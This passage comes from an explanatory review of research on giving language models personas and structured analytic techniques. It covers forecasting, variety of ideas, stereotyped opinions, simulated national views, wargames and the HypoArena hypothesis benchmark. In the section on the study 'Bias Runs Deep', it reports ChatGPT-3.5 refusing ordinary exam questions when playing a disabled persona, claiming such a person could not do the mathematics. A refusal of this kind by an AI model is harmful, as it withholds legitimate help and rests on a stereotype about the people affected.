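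Even if the gap came entirely from experience, it shows only that a persona can change a forecast, not that it generally makes forecasts more accurate. An economist who remembers the 1970s looks wise in a year when inflation surges, but would have been too pessimistic in most of the years before it. To choose a persona that improves a forecast, whoever writes the prompt has to know in advance which experience will be relevant.

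None of these persona experiments used the strongest models of late 2026. Most used models from the GPT-4o period, and even the GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash that Ji and colleagues tested are weaker than GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5. The older results don't clearly show how personas would affect newer models. Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that larger models made better use of expert personas tailored to the question but were no less sensitive to names and colours. Hu and colleagues' results suggest that personas could improve tone more, but harm recall more, in models trained to follow prompts more closely.

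*Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) tested how well models including GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5 could predict the results of economics studies, most of them randomised experiments, from the researchers' published plans. On the same 862 questions, GPT-6 Astra's mean squared error was 29 percent lower than GPT-5.1's. Vivalt also tried asking the models to compare each study with similar research or to consider a mixture of scenarios, but neither prompt consistently improved accuracy across the models. Neither was a persona, though the second had a similar aim of making the model consider alternatives.

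## Whether different personas produce different ideas

A persona that slightly lowers a model's accuracy may still be worth using if it produces an explanation that answers without a persona miss. In two 2026 studies, panels of personas produced more varied ideas than the same number of answers without personas. But both studies used invention tasks, such as coming up with fitness products or new uses for a fork, and when the panel was small, asking the model directly for variety worked at least as well.

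### Variety between personas and within one

Suppose five personas each list four explanations for the troop movement. The lists may differ from one another, which is variety between personas, and each list may range widely, which is variety within a persona. The lists can differ even when each one is narrow. If the interior minister suggests riots, separatists, smugglers and a prison break, the list looks nothing like the general's, but all four items explain the movement as internal policing.

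Answers can also differ in wording but not in substance. The general's "live-fire drills" and the diplomat's "scheduled manoeuvres" both explain the activity as a military exercise. Since a persona reliably changes a model's tone, a measure of variety that counts differences in wording will make almost any panel seem to produce different ideas.

### How researchers measure variety

One common method relies on text embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a piece of text, and texts with similar meanings usually get similar lists. The distance between texts with embeddings a and b is

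distance = 1 − (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The fraction is called the cosine similarity, and it equals 1 when the two lists point in the same direction.

Wording can distort similarity scores based on embeddings. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (Deng, Brucks and Toubia, 2026) gives the example of two people who both suggested eating more fruit. Their suggestions had a similarity of only 0.37 because they were phrased differently. A model's descriptions of a smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope had a similarity of 0.71, largely because both mentioned sensors, tracking and an app. A persona's stereotyped phrasing would also increase the measured variety, even if the ideas were the same.

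The alternative is to sort ideas into categories and count them. Deng and colleagues labelled every fitness product with one of nine health goals, one of nine psychological needs and one of ten product forms, which allows 810 combinations. A portable dumbbell set for holidays, for example, is labelled as strength, convenience and traditional equipment. Differences in phrasing don't affect this method, but the choice of categories does. A folding pull-up bar for travellers would probably get the same three labels as the dumbbells, so the two would count as the same idea. The labelling is also imperfect, since two language models working separately agreed on 77 percent of labels.

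Counting categories and measuring embedding distance can give opposite results. *Breaking Homogeneity* (Moon, Cho and colleagues, 2026) compared people's unusual uses for a book, a fork and a tin can with a model's. People's answers covered 0.74 distinct categories per use, compared with 0.28 for the model's plain answers. But the average embedding distance was smaller for people (0.149) than for the model (0.195).

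Moon and colleagues also used embeddings to check whether personas differ by more than chance variation from one answer to the next:

separation = average distance between answers from different personas − average distance between answers from the same persona

A separation of zero would mean that switching personas changes the answer no more than asking the same persona again. On five open-ended questions, the separation was 0.068 for five randomly chosen personas and 0.126 for five that the researchers had generated to be very different from one another. The personas therefore changed the answers, though this measure cannot show how much of the change was in tone.

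None of these measures shows whether an idea is good. An absurd explanation for the troop movement would add at least as much variety to a list as a sensible one would.

### Fitness products from 99 personas

Deng and colleagues asked 99 people for ten fitness product ideas each, one at a time. They then ran GPT-4o in 99 separate sessions under the same procedure, first with no persona and then with each of two sets of 99 personas. One set was fitness entrepreneurs, such as the founder of the clothing company Lululemon. The other was drawn at random from a public collection of ordinary characters, including a retired politician who had campaigned for library funding. Every group had about the same number of ideas, so the sessions without a persona served as a control of similar size.

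| Measure | People | No persona | Entrepreneurs | Ordinary personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct combinations among all ideas | 208 | 89 | 164 | 208 |
| Categories covered by ten first ideas | 14.3 | 8.7 | 12.3 | 14.1 |
| New categories added per idea | 1.020 | 1.023 | 0.985 | 0.875 |

The ordinary personas more than doubled the number of combinations, matching the number people produced. Since this is a count of categories, different phrasing alone cannot easily explain the increase. Raising the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, added only eight combinations to the plain sessions, and at a still higher setting the text was often garbled.

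The second row measures variety between sessions, using only each session's first idea because earlier ideas can influence later ones. Deng and colleagues think plain sessions start from similar ideas because a model blends the knowledge of millions of writers, whereas each person knows only a small part of it. A persona makes the model draw on one part more than the others. The entrepreneurs may have added less variety because they often appear together in the same texts, which would lead the model towards similar ideas.

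The third row measures variety within a session, as the average number of new categories that each further idea adds. The maximum is three, one for each label. A low figure indicates fixation, the tendency for early ideas to constrain later ones. People and GPT-4o without a persona were equally fixated. Ordinary personas made GPT-4o significantly more fixated, as expected, because the persona stays in the prompt and influences every idea on the list. The entrepreneur personas made no significant difference.

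Using a single persona may therefore narrow an analysis. An analyst who asks the AI for ten explanations only as the interior minister could get fewer distinct ones than from a prompt with no persona, even though a panel of personas that includes the minister might produce more.

Newer models have the same problem, and the first ideas from GPT-5.6 Sol were even less varied than GPT-4o's. Groups of ten first ideas from plain sessions covered only 4.2 categories, about half as many as GPT-4o's. Ordinary personas raised this to 13.1, but they again increased fixation, lowering the number of new categories per idea from 0.992 to 0.816. The choice of persona mattered less than before, since entrepreneurs and ordinary characters were about equally good at varying the first idea.

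### Adding step-by-step revision

In their second study, Deng and colleagues tried to reduce fixation with chain-of-thought prompting, which tells a model to work through a task in steps. Here the model wrote ten short titles, revised them to be bolder and more distinct from one another, and then expanded them into full ideas. With no persona, this raised GPT-4o's rate of new categories from 1.023 to 1.354 per idea. With ordinary personas, the rate rose from 0.875 to 1.067, slightly above that of a plain session. Combining the two methods produced the most combinations in all three models tested:

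| Distinct combinations from 99 sessions | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 89 | 63 | 68 |
| Stepwise revision only | 162 | 135 | 144 |
| Ordinary personas only | 208 | 215 | 198 |
| Both | 264 | 274 | 263 |

It is unclear how much of this gain came from working in steps, because the prompt also asked for distinct ideas and the model produced all ten at once. Adding the steps to personas helped less when the model produced ideas one at a time.

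People who followed a similar procedure did not produce more varied ideas. Deng and colleagues suggest that a model can follow an instruction to break away from its earlier ideas more easily than a person can. But the people had to make each idea as different as possible from its own first version, while the model had to make its ideas different from one another. A person could therefore follow the instruction perfectly and still end up with ten similar ideas.

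The large advantage of personas over stepwise revision in the table comes from 99 sessions, many more than most people would run. In groups of ten sessions, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 52 combinations with revision alone and 53 with ordinary personas alone, while Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 52 and 51. Revision makes each list more varied but leaves the lists similar to one another, so further sessions add less and less. Personas make the lists differ more from session to session, which matters more as the number of sessions grows. For a panel of five, a plain request for distinct ideas may therefore work as well as personas.

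### Five personas against a request for creativity

Moon and colleagues tested panels of that size with the model Gemma 4 31B on the alternative-uses task, a standard creativity test that asks for unusual uses of everyday objects. For each of seven objects, each method produced 25 uses, five in each of five answers. The plain prompt had as many answers as the personas, so the comparison was also budget-matched.

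The researchers began with 997 personas and tried several ways of choosing five. One was to pick at random. Another was to find the set S whose two most similar members are as far apart as possible:

choose S to maximise the smallest distance d(p, p′) between any two personas p and p′ in S

The researchers also generated new personas by having a language model repeatedly rewrite existing ones to make them less like the rest. A program kept the rewrites that succeeded, which enlarged the pool to 1,869, and the researchers again picked the five that differed most from one another. These methods used only the personas' descriptions, so the same five could be used for any task. For comparison, the researchers tested personas written for each task, and a prompt that included no persona but defined creativity and asked for it directly.

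| Method | Spread of answers | Categories per use | Usefulness (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 1.42 | 0.288 | 4.30 |
| Random personas | 1.54 | 0.331 | 4.28 |
| Most different personas in the pool | 1.96 | 0.357 | 4.23 |
| Generated personas | 2.53 | 0.431 | 4.08 |
| Personas written for the task | 3.46 | 0.561 | 3.59 |
| Direct request for creativity | 5.15 | 0.503 | 3.38 |
| Generated personas and direct request | 6.11 | 0.580 | 3.38 |

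Spread is the volume that the answers' embeddings fill when plotted in five dimensions. Another language model scored the answers' usefulness, and its scores had a correlation of about 0.6 with those of human raters.

Five random personas, the closest match here to an improvised panel, raised the number of categories per use by only 15 percent. The generated personas raised it by 50 percent, but the direct request raised it by 75 percent and gave twice the spread of the generated personas. The direct request also made the uses much less practical, which would be a serious drawback for an analyst who has to check each suggestion. Combining the generated personas with the direct request increased variety further without making the uses any less practical than the direct request alone did.

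Personas written for the task did better than the direct request on categories but worse on spread, so which method looks more varied depends on the measure. Such personas can also contain hints about the answer, as the interior minister persona did in the border crisis.

Choosing very different personas does not guarantee very different answers. Across 14 ways of assembling a panel, the correlation between the diversity of the personas and the diversity of their answers was 0.40 on this task, with a 90 percent confidence interval from −0.19 to 0.78. However, in all six direct comparisons, panels chosen to be as different as possible produced more varied answers than panels chosen to represent the whole pool. A panel that mirrors a population may therefore not be the best for finding new ideas.

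Moon and colleagues also tested nonsense personas, which they made by replacing the meaningful words in real personas with invented ones. The answers had a greater average embedding distance than those from the generated personas, even after the researchers deleted any invented words from them. But only 69 percent of the suggested uses were valid, compared with 98 percent for the generated personas, so measuring distance alone would have made the nonsense personas look better.

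### The spread of probability judgments

A panel could also help by giving different estimates of how likely each explanation is. Kamath, Madathil and colleagues (2026), in *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences*, tested whether personas make models' opinions vary as much as people's do. They adapted 210 everyday inferences, such as whether crops perished after a drought, from an existing test of common sense, and had 25 to 30 people rate the likelihood of each from 0 to 100. They also collected 30 ratings of each inference from eight reasoning models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

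The researchers measured the spread of ratings by their differential entropy:

h = −∫ f(x) log f(x) dx

Here f(x) is the probability density of a rating x, and h is larger when ratings are more scattered. Gemini 3's ratings were less scattered than people's on every item, and the other models almost never matched the human spread. People disagreed most about effects that were neither very likely nor very unlikely, while the models seldom gave ratings in the middle of the scale.

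For 30 of the items, Kamath and colleagues gave the model a different persona for each of its 30 ratings. Some personas were demographic, such as a 23-year-old barista in Ottawa who is saving to travel, and others described a personality. Neither kind made the model's ratings vary as much as people's. This resembles the economist personas' nearly identical inflation forecasts and may have a similar cause. A barista's travel plans, for example, have little bearing on whether a drought kills crops. Personas whose experience bears on the question might disagree more, as the older and younger economists did about inflation in 2021.

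Personas fell short in a similar way on survey questions. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) found that personas based on people's values gave more varied answers than prompts that only named a country, but still much less varied than those of real respondents. Most of the improvement in accuracy came from the first few personas.

A narrow spread is not necessarily a mistake, since the everyday inferences have no correct ratings to compare with. But if five personas all put the chance of invasion near 10 percent, an analyst may take their agreement as confirmation when the model would have given almost the same figure whichever persona it was given.

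### Counting what a panel adds

Suppose an analyst gives the border question to five personas, and each offers four explanations. That makes 20 statements, but once the analyst merges those that differ only in wording, seven distinct explanations remain. Five plain answers, also with four explanations each, had already produced six of the seven. The personas' gain is

7 − 6 = 1

If the analyst had compared the panel with just one plain answer containing four of these explanations, the gain would have looked like three.

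An extra explanation from the personas is useful only if it fits the evidence. Suppose four explanations fit, and the answers without personas included three of them (an exercise, coercion and invasion) along with three ideas that don't fit. If the personas add the fourth, internal policing, coverage rises from 3/4 to 4/4. If they instead add a military parade when none is scheduled, coverage stays at 3/4 and the analyst has another idea to rule out.

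Subtracting the totals gives the number of new explanations here only because the personas also found all six explanations from the plain answers. If they had found only four of those six, three of their seven would be new, and the analyst would miss two by relying on the panel alone. The analyst therefore needs to compare the lists themselves, preferably over several runs, because another five plain answers might have mentioned internal policing by chance.

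No published study appears to have compared equal numbers of persona and plain answers on an analytic problem and checked which additions were relevant. Deng and colleagues leave hypothesis generation and strategic scenario planning as open questions. Their results may not carry over to these tasks, because a company looking for products can use almost any number of good ideas, while a troop movement has only a few plausible explanations. Plain answers may already include most of those, leaving less for personas to add.

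## Stereotypes in persona-based answers

A panel of personas is less useful if each member gives only the stock opinion of its group. A short label such as "a Russian" or "a religious person" contains little information, so a language model fills in the rest from what people most often write about that group, and much of that writing comes from outsiders. The answer therefore tends to be the view that people associate with the group, with little of the disagreement inside it. Such labels sharply lowered the accuracy of some models in 2023. The accuracy of newer models seems less affected, but they still give stereotyped opinions, which is a problem for anyone who wants to simulate a foreign government's thinking.

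### Identities that lowered exam scores

In *Bias Runs Deep*, Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) gave models 19 personas that differed in race, gender, religion, disability or politics. The models answered 24 sets of questions on subjects such as mathematics, law and medicine, where none of these identities should matter. The researchers compared each persona with a baseline persona, "a human", which did about as well as no persona. With 80 percent of the personas, ChatGPT-3.5 scored significantly lower than the baseline on at least one set.

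One set out of 24 is a low bar, but some of the losses were large and widespread. The researchers measured them in relative terms:

relative drop = (accuracy as a human − accuracy as the persona) ÷ accuracy as a human

The drops in accuracy given here are relative, so a fall from 60 percent correct to 39 percent is a drop of 35 percent. Accuracy fell by an average of more than 35 percent for both the physically disabled and religious personas, and by 69 percent for the religious persona in college chemistry. The man, woman and white personas had no significant overall drop.

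Many of the errors were refusals, including 58 percent of the disabled persona's errors. The model wrote, for example, that a physically disabled person could not do the mathematics. Yet when the researchers asked ChatGPT-3.5 directly, it answered that disability does not affect mathematical ability. The model was also 39 percent less accurate as a Trump supporter than as an Obama supporter on college mathematics questions that it answered under both personas. Refusals are easy to spot, but a reader would have no sign that the persona had contributed to one of these wrong answers.

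The prompts were partly responsible for this behaviour, since one of the three versions told the model to "closely mirror the knowledge and abilities of this persona" and left it to guess what those abilities were. Adding an instruction to avoid stereotypical assumptions made little difference, but adding a relevant profession, as in "a physically disabled historian" for history questions, greatly reduced the losses, perhaps because it replaced a harmful stereotype with a helpful one.

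Of the four models in the study, GPT-4-Turbo showed the least bias, but it still performed significantly worse with 42 percent of personas. A later version of ChatGPT-3.5 did so with every persona. A more recent study, *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues, 2026), told two models the nationality, gender and experience of the programmer they were helping, and collected more than 35,000 programs. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell by an average of 1.54 percentage points. GPT-OSS-120B became more accurate with all 18 descriptions, so the added text may have mattered more than the identity it described. However, the models were not asked to play these programmers, and they might have done worse if they had been.

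Stereotypes can also appear when a user asks the model to invent the panel. *When LLMs Imagine People* (2026) examined 120,000 characters created by 12 models and measured how strongly traits were associated, such as sexual orientation and occupation. GPT-5 was among the most biased models, and the older GPT-4 was among the least. Prompting the models to be less biased did not reduce the bias enough.

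### How to measure a caricature

Exams cannot show whether a persona's opinions are stereotyped. *CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023) proposed a measure of caricature in open-ended answers. It defines a caricature as an answer that a reader can tell apart from an ordinary person's and that exaggerates what is typical of the persona at the expense of the topic.

To test the first feature, they trained a program to distinguish the persona's comments from those of "a person" on the same topic. For the second, they also had the persona write with no topic, which brought out the words most typical of it. They then placed every text on a scale running from the topic's typical words to the persona's, and calculated

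exaggeration = (persona on topic − person on topic) ÷ (persona with no topic − person on topic)

Each term is the average position of 100 texts. If texts by "a person" on the topic score 0.1, texts by the persona on the topic score 0.3, and texts by the persona with no topic score 0.5, exaggeration is (0.3 − 0.1)/(0.5 − 0.1), or 0.5. A value near 1 means the persona's texts are much the same whatever the topic.

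The researchers ran this test on GPT-4 with 15 personas. In a simulated online forum, the non-binary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative personas had the highest exaggeration scores. For instance, when the topic was computers and electronics, the non-binary persona wrote mostly about identity. Broad topics produced more caricature than narrow ones, and for health the scores fell steadily as the topic became more specific. An analyst might therefore learn more by asking a model playing the neighbour's general how to supply two brigades along a single railway line than by asking it for thoughts on security, although the study did not test professions.

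Answers can be stereotyped even when the exaggeration score is low. The woman persona scored low, but when the prompt gave no topic, the model using that persona wrote a glowing review of a vacuum cleaner.

### Outsiders' views and missing disagreement

Caricature scores compare a model's answers only with one another. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) compared models' answers with those of 3,200 people. Some participants answered as themselves, and others as members of a group they did not belong to. The researchers checked which set of answers the models' resembled more, using 16 identities, four models and six measures of similarity.

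One question asked what it is like to be a member of the persona's group in America today. The white persona's answers were significantly closer to outsiders' imitations than to group members' own answers in 23 of the 24 combinations of model and measure. The same was true in 18 combinations for the persona with impaired vision and 16 for the non-binary persona. On political questions, the result held for the last two personas but mostly not for the white one. Tasks such as judging whether a message was offensive showed no clear effect. In one answer about immigration, GPT-4, responding as a person with impaired vision, dwelt on being unable to see the crowds at the border.

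Wang and colleagues trace the stereotypes in persona-based answers to the training text. People seldom mention their own identity when they write, so a passage that names a group is often an outsider's description of its members. White people, for example, rarely remark on being white. Replacing a group's label with a name common in that group made the Black personas more like real Black people, though the match was still imperfect.

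The models' answers also varied less than people's on nearly every measure. Across 100 answers to a question, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 tended to cover only three of the five positions on a rating scale. Raising the temperature made GPT-4's text incoherent before its answers became as varied in meaning as people's.

Wang and colleagues attribute this flattening to the way training rewards likely text, but that explanation seems incomplete. In the first stage of training, developers usually minimise the cross-entropy loss:

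loss = −Σ p(x) log q(x)

Here p(x) is how often a continuation x occurs in the training text, and q(x) is the probability the model gives it. The loss is lowest when q equals p, so if 70 percent of a group's writers favour a policy and 30 percent oppose it, a model that minimised the loss would produce both views in those proportions. Later training, which teaches a model to give a single preferred response, may do more to remove the minority view. *SimBench* (2026), cited by Fröhling, Rupprecht and colleagues (2026) in *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models*, found that models without this later training better reproduced people's answers where people disagreed. All four of Wang and colleagues' models had received later training, so their experiment cannot separate the two causes.

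### The default national viewpoint

Even without a persona, a model's answers reflect some populations' opinions more than others. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, gave one of Anthropic's models 2,556 questions from international surveys. Its answers were most like those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Translating the questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not make its answers closest to those of people who speak that language.

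Overall, asking how someone from a particular country would respond brought the model's answers closer to that country's survey answers, but some of the changes reflected stereotypes. About 31 percent of Russians said that sex between unmarried adults was morally unacceptable, as did a similar share of Americans. The model gave this answer a probability of 0.8 percent by default. When the prompt mentioned Russia, the probability rose to 73.9 percent, and the model cited traditional family values and Orthodox Christianity as its reasons. The prompt created a large difference between the two countries where the survey found almost none, and increased the error for Russia from about 30 percentage points to 43.

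Newer models estimate national differences more accurately. Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, asked four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, to estimate how people in 40 countries would answer questions about values. They plotted the results on a map with one axis from traditional to secular values and another from concern with security to self-expression. The models' estimates were 0.49 to 0.62 units from a country's latest survey position when the prompt didn't name the country, and 0.15 to 0.24 units away when it did. For comparison, the average country is 0.40 units from the centre of the map.

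These pictures were often out of date. On average, a model's estimate best matched a survey taken 4.5 to 7 years before the latest one, depending on the model. In the ten countries that had moved in a clear direction, the models typically reproduced only 45 to 68 percent of the change. Naming the latest survey's year did not improve their estimates for that year. *ChronoCulture* (2026) likewise found that when a prompt gave no date, more than half of each model's predictions matched an earlier survey better than the newest.

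Daryani and colleagues asked for estimates of a whole population, which is different from asking a model to play one of its members. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, compared the two kinds of prompt on 101 survey questions and 13 countries. One prompt told the model to answer as if it came from the country, and the other asked how someone from there would answer. The researchers measured

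improvement = distance of the plain answer from people's answers − distance of the prompted answer from people's answers

| Model | Playing someone from the country | Predicting that person's answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Prediction worked better than role-play for every model except Claude. For Russia, GPT-5.4 improved by 0.081 when it predicted and by only 0.012 when it played a Russian. The largest average gains closed only about a fifth of the original distance. Some distance was unavoidable because the model gave one answer to each question, while people's answers varied.

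The gains came mostly from well-known differences, such as how religious a country is. The models did worse on trust in institutions and attitudes to democracy, and GPT-5.4 missed China's unusually high trust. This weakness matters for the border crisis because the case for internal policing depends on how people in the province view their government.

### When more detail helps

Fröhling and colleagues tested when personal details bring a model's answers closer to a real population's. They used four surveys from the United States and Germany and six openly available models. For each participant, they wrote a persona from five of that person's survey answers and had the model predict the person's answer to another question. They then compared the spread of the predictions with that of the real answers.

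Personas worked best on questions that divided people, while models without personas did better where most people agreed. This makes sense because a model's default answer is often the majority view, so extra information helps mainly in predicting who will disagree with it.

Picking the five survey answers most strongly correlated with the target question also gave better results than letting the language model choose the answers. A general's past deployment decisions would probably be more informative than age or home town, but an analyst has no survey of foreign generals to calculate the correlations from.

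Fröhling and colleagues also describe two studies in which richer profiles helped. Park and colleagues (2026) found that long interviews and detailed survey records predicted individuals' answers about equally well, and much better than age, gender, race and political ideology alone. Xie and colleagues (2026) found that adding attributes made simulated populations more realistic. But irrelevant details can lower accuracy, as in the tests with names and favourite colours.

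How the model uses a profile may matter as much as the profile's length. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLMs with Cognitive-Affective Personality Inference for Simulating Human Social-Psychological Behavior*, split the task into three steps. The model first turned a profile into traits, such as aversion to uncertainty, without seeing the situation. It then described how someone with those traits would feel in the situation, and finally chose a response using only that description. Across four models, this method matched the results of two groups of psychology experiments better than demographic descriptions or life stories did. The experiments covered topics such as attitudes to campus drinking, which are very different from a general staff's decisions.

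### Playing a foreign government

Surveys describe the views of the public, which may differ greatly from those of the people who order troops to a border. Simulated crises come closer to the decisions those people face. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) had six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ChatGPT 5.2, play governments and other organisations in four exercises that students at American universities had already completed. The models chose the same action as the students 25 to 54 percent of the time in the first round and 16 to 33 percent in the second. Each choice had three to six options, so random guessing would have matched the students about 17 to 33 percent of the time.

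The models' justifications were mostly about stability, cooperation and reducing risk, with little about how to defeat a rival. A model assigned the role of Russia or China can apparently keep much of its usual outlook, which would reproduce the mirror imaging that a red cell is supposed to prevent. But the students were not Russian or Chinese officials, so the models' answers could differ from theirs without being wrong.

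Earlier wargames give mixed evidence on whether a leader's character affects a model's choices. Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, compared 214 national security experts with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o as advisers to the American side in a crisis with China. Describing the simulated players as pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to the models' choices, and their simulated discussions had what the researchers called a "farcical harmony". In *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (2024), making the leaders of two fictional countries "hawks" or "doves" did change the outcome. The prompts may explain the difference, since the doves were given a goal, to avoid war at all costs, whereas a trait such as pacifism leaves the model to work out what the person would do. But the games also differed in other ways.

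### What a stereotyped persona can still contribute

A stereotype can suggest something worth checking even if it is a poor guide to what someone believes. For example, the interior minister persona draws attention to internal policing because interior ministers stereotypically worry about riots. This is useful even if the real minister doesn't worry about them.

Wang and colleagues provide indirect support for this use. They gave models three open-ended tasks, such as naming the possible harms of an app that lets people rent personalities, and measured the range of distinct answers. Plain prompts generally produced the narrowest range. Demographic personas widened it, but personas based on other characteristics, including personality types and even star signs, widened it as much or more. The researchers did not check whether the additional answers were relevant, and some of the variety came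 from personas mentioning their own invented lives. Still, the result suggests that a panel meant only to collect ideas has little need for labels such as race or gender.

A government's recent speeches, orders and budgets seem more promising for predicting what it will do than a longer description of its nationality, because they could correct a model's information when it is several years old. No published study appears to have tested whether such documents help a model predict an opponent's decisions. The speeches could also mislead the model, because officials often write them to influence foreign governments.

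## Structured analytic techniques carried out by language models

A structured analytic technique gives a language model steps to follow rather than a person to imitate, so it should depend less on stereotypes than a persona does. *Before the Action* (Zhong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports the main test of the approach. In its benchmark, HypoArena, models form hypotheses from inconclusive evidence, with or without structured techniques. The techniques helped some models and harmed others, and the average effect across 15 models was close to zero.

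### Cases with the conclusions removed

Experts usually write a report after they have reached a conclusion, so a report on a chemical explosion will include its cause. Zhong and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to turn finished documents into 988 cases meant to recreate the earlier stage, when several explanations were still open. One AI agent removed the conclusions and causal claims but kept facts such as timings, instrument readings and operators' actions. Another checked whether the case still revealed the answer and sent faulty drafts back for revision. For scientific papers, the first agent also searched earlier literature so that the case read like the background to an unsolved problem.

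Of these cases, 625 came from biomedicine, machine learning and social science, and the model had to give a single hypothesis and a plan for testing it. The other 363 came from finance, IT failures and accident investigations, and the model could give any number of hypotheses, each with supporting evidence. Experts checked 60 cases and found that 92 percent met every criterion, including the requirement that a case allow several plausible hypotheses.

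HypoArena does not test whether a model finds the true cause. The researchers derived a reference set of hypotheses from each original document, but used it as another competitor, not as an answer key. For accidents, they told GPT-5.4 to approach the case from a different angle than the official finding. A model's hypothesis can therefore earn a high rating even if the investigators had ruled it out.

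### Comparing answers in pairs

A judge model, Seed 2.0 Pro, read each case with two anonymous answers and decided which one reasoned better from the evidence. It judged every pair twice, with the order swapped, in case it favoured whichever answer came first. The researchers then converted the verdicts into ratings with a statistical model that allows for ties. If two competitors have strengths a and b, and θ sets how common ties are, then

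P(A wins) = a ÷ (a + b + θ√(ab))

P(tie) = θ√(ab) ÷ (a + b + θ√(ab))

With a = 2, b = 1 and θ = 0.5, A wins 54 percent of the time, B wins 27 percent and they tie 19 percent. Ratings express these strengths on a scale on which every competitor starts at 1,500.

To check the judge, experts in finance, social science and biomedicine compared 1,500 pairs of answers themselves. The researchers measured how well the two rankings of models matched with Kendall's τ:

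τ = (pairs of models ranked in the same order − pairs ranked in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

Overall τ was 0.90, so the judge and the experts put about 95 percent of pairs in the same order. Agreement was nearly perfect in finance (0.97) and high in social science (0.85), but much lower in biomedicine (0.53, or about 76 percent of pairs). A second judge model produced a similar ranking to the first, although the two agreed on only 66 percent of individual verdicts. These checks support the ranking of models more than the comparison between answers produced with and without the techniques, because the second judge evaluated only answers produced without them and the experts' ranking did not separate the two groups.

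The researchers also told the judge to prefer a few well-grounded hypotheses to many loosely grounded ones. This discourages padding, but it means the ratings don't measure coverage, because an answer that leaves out a relevant explanation can beat a longer one that includes it.

### Twelve techniques and fifteen models

In the baseline mode, a model read the case and answered directly. In the agent mode, it chose from a library of 12 techniques and ran them in sequence, passing its notes from each step to the next. The library's version of ACH marks each item of evidence as consistent, inconsistent or not applicable. Other techniques are for identifying fragile assumptions, putting events in order or arguing against the leading hypothesis.

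Some techniques work much like perspective prompts. In brainstorming, the model considers technical, human, organisational and contrarian viewpoints before narrowing its list of ideas. In red hat analysis, as in a red cell, it reconstructs what a key person knew and what pressures they faced. For the border crisis, a model might brainstorm explanations, use red hat analysis to consider the situation from the position of the neighbour's general staff, and then fill in an ACH matrix.

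The table shows how much each model's rating changed when it used the techniques. The last two columns are an interpretation of the published ratings, because Zhong and colleagues did not compare the two groups of fields.

| Model | All six fields | Three sciences (one hypothesis) | Finance, IT and safety (several) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | +88 | +33 | +144 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | +26 | +10 | +42 |
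| GLM-5.1 | +19 | −34 | +72 |
| Kimi K2.6 | +9 | −12 | +29 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +7 | +4 | +11 |
| GLM-5 | +7 | −7 | +22 |
| GPT-5.4 | +6 | −11 | +24 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +6 | −12 | +24 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | +3 | −31 | +36 |
| Qwen 3.6 Max | 0 | −18 | +18 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | −5 | −40 | +29 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −28 | −35 | −21 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −39 | −69 | −10 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | −44 | −54 | −34 |
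| Claude Opus 4.6 | −58 | −101 | −15 |
| **Average** | **0** | **−25** | **+25** |

Among the largest changes, Kimi K2.5 went from winning 12 percent of its comparisons without the techniques to 21 percent with them, while Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 72 to 57 percent. A model's baseline rating barely predicted whether it would benefit (the rank correlation between rating and change was −0.10), so the results give little indication of how the techniques would affect the stronger models of late 2026.

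The study did not compare the techniques with a direct-answer method that did the same amount of work. A model that works through several techniques produces much more text than one that answers directly, so some of the gains may come from the extra work. A fairer test would give the direct method the same number of steps, for instance by having the model write several direct answers and merge them. The extra work does not explain the losses as easily, because those models did worse despite doing more.

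Zhong and colleagues also rated the agent mode as a whole, not each technique separately. If brainstorming and ACH had opposite effects, the ratings would show only the combined effect.

### When a case calls for several hypotheses

For all 15 models, the change in rating was more favourable in finance, IT and safety than in the sciences. GLM-5.1 gained about 95 points in finance and lost about 55 in biomedicine. Eleven models gained on average where they could offer several hypotheses, but only three did where they had to offer one. The pattern holds without Kimi K2.5, which had unusually large gains, with averages of +16 and −29.

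A plausible explanation is that techniques for producing alternatives are more useful when the answer can include several of them. In the sciences, the model had to choose one hypothesis or combine several into a vaguer claim. But the two groups of fields also differ in other ways. Putting events in order probably helps more with explaining an accident than with developing a theory of consumer behaviour, and the science cases drew on several papers instead of a single record. To isolate the effect of allowing several hypotheses, researchers would have to run the same cases both ways, asking for one hypothesis in some trials and several in others.

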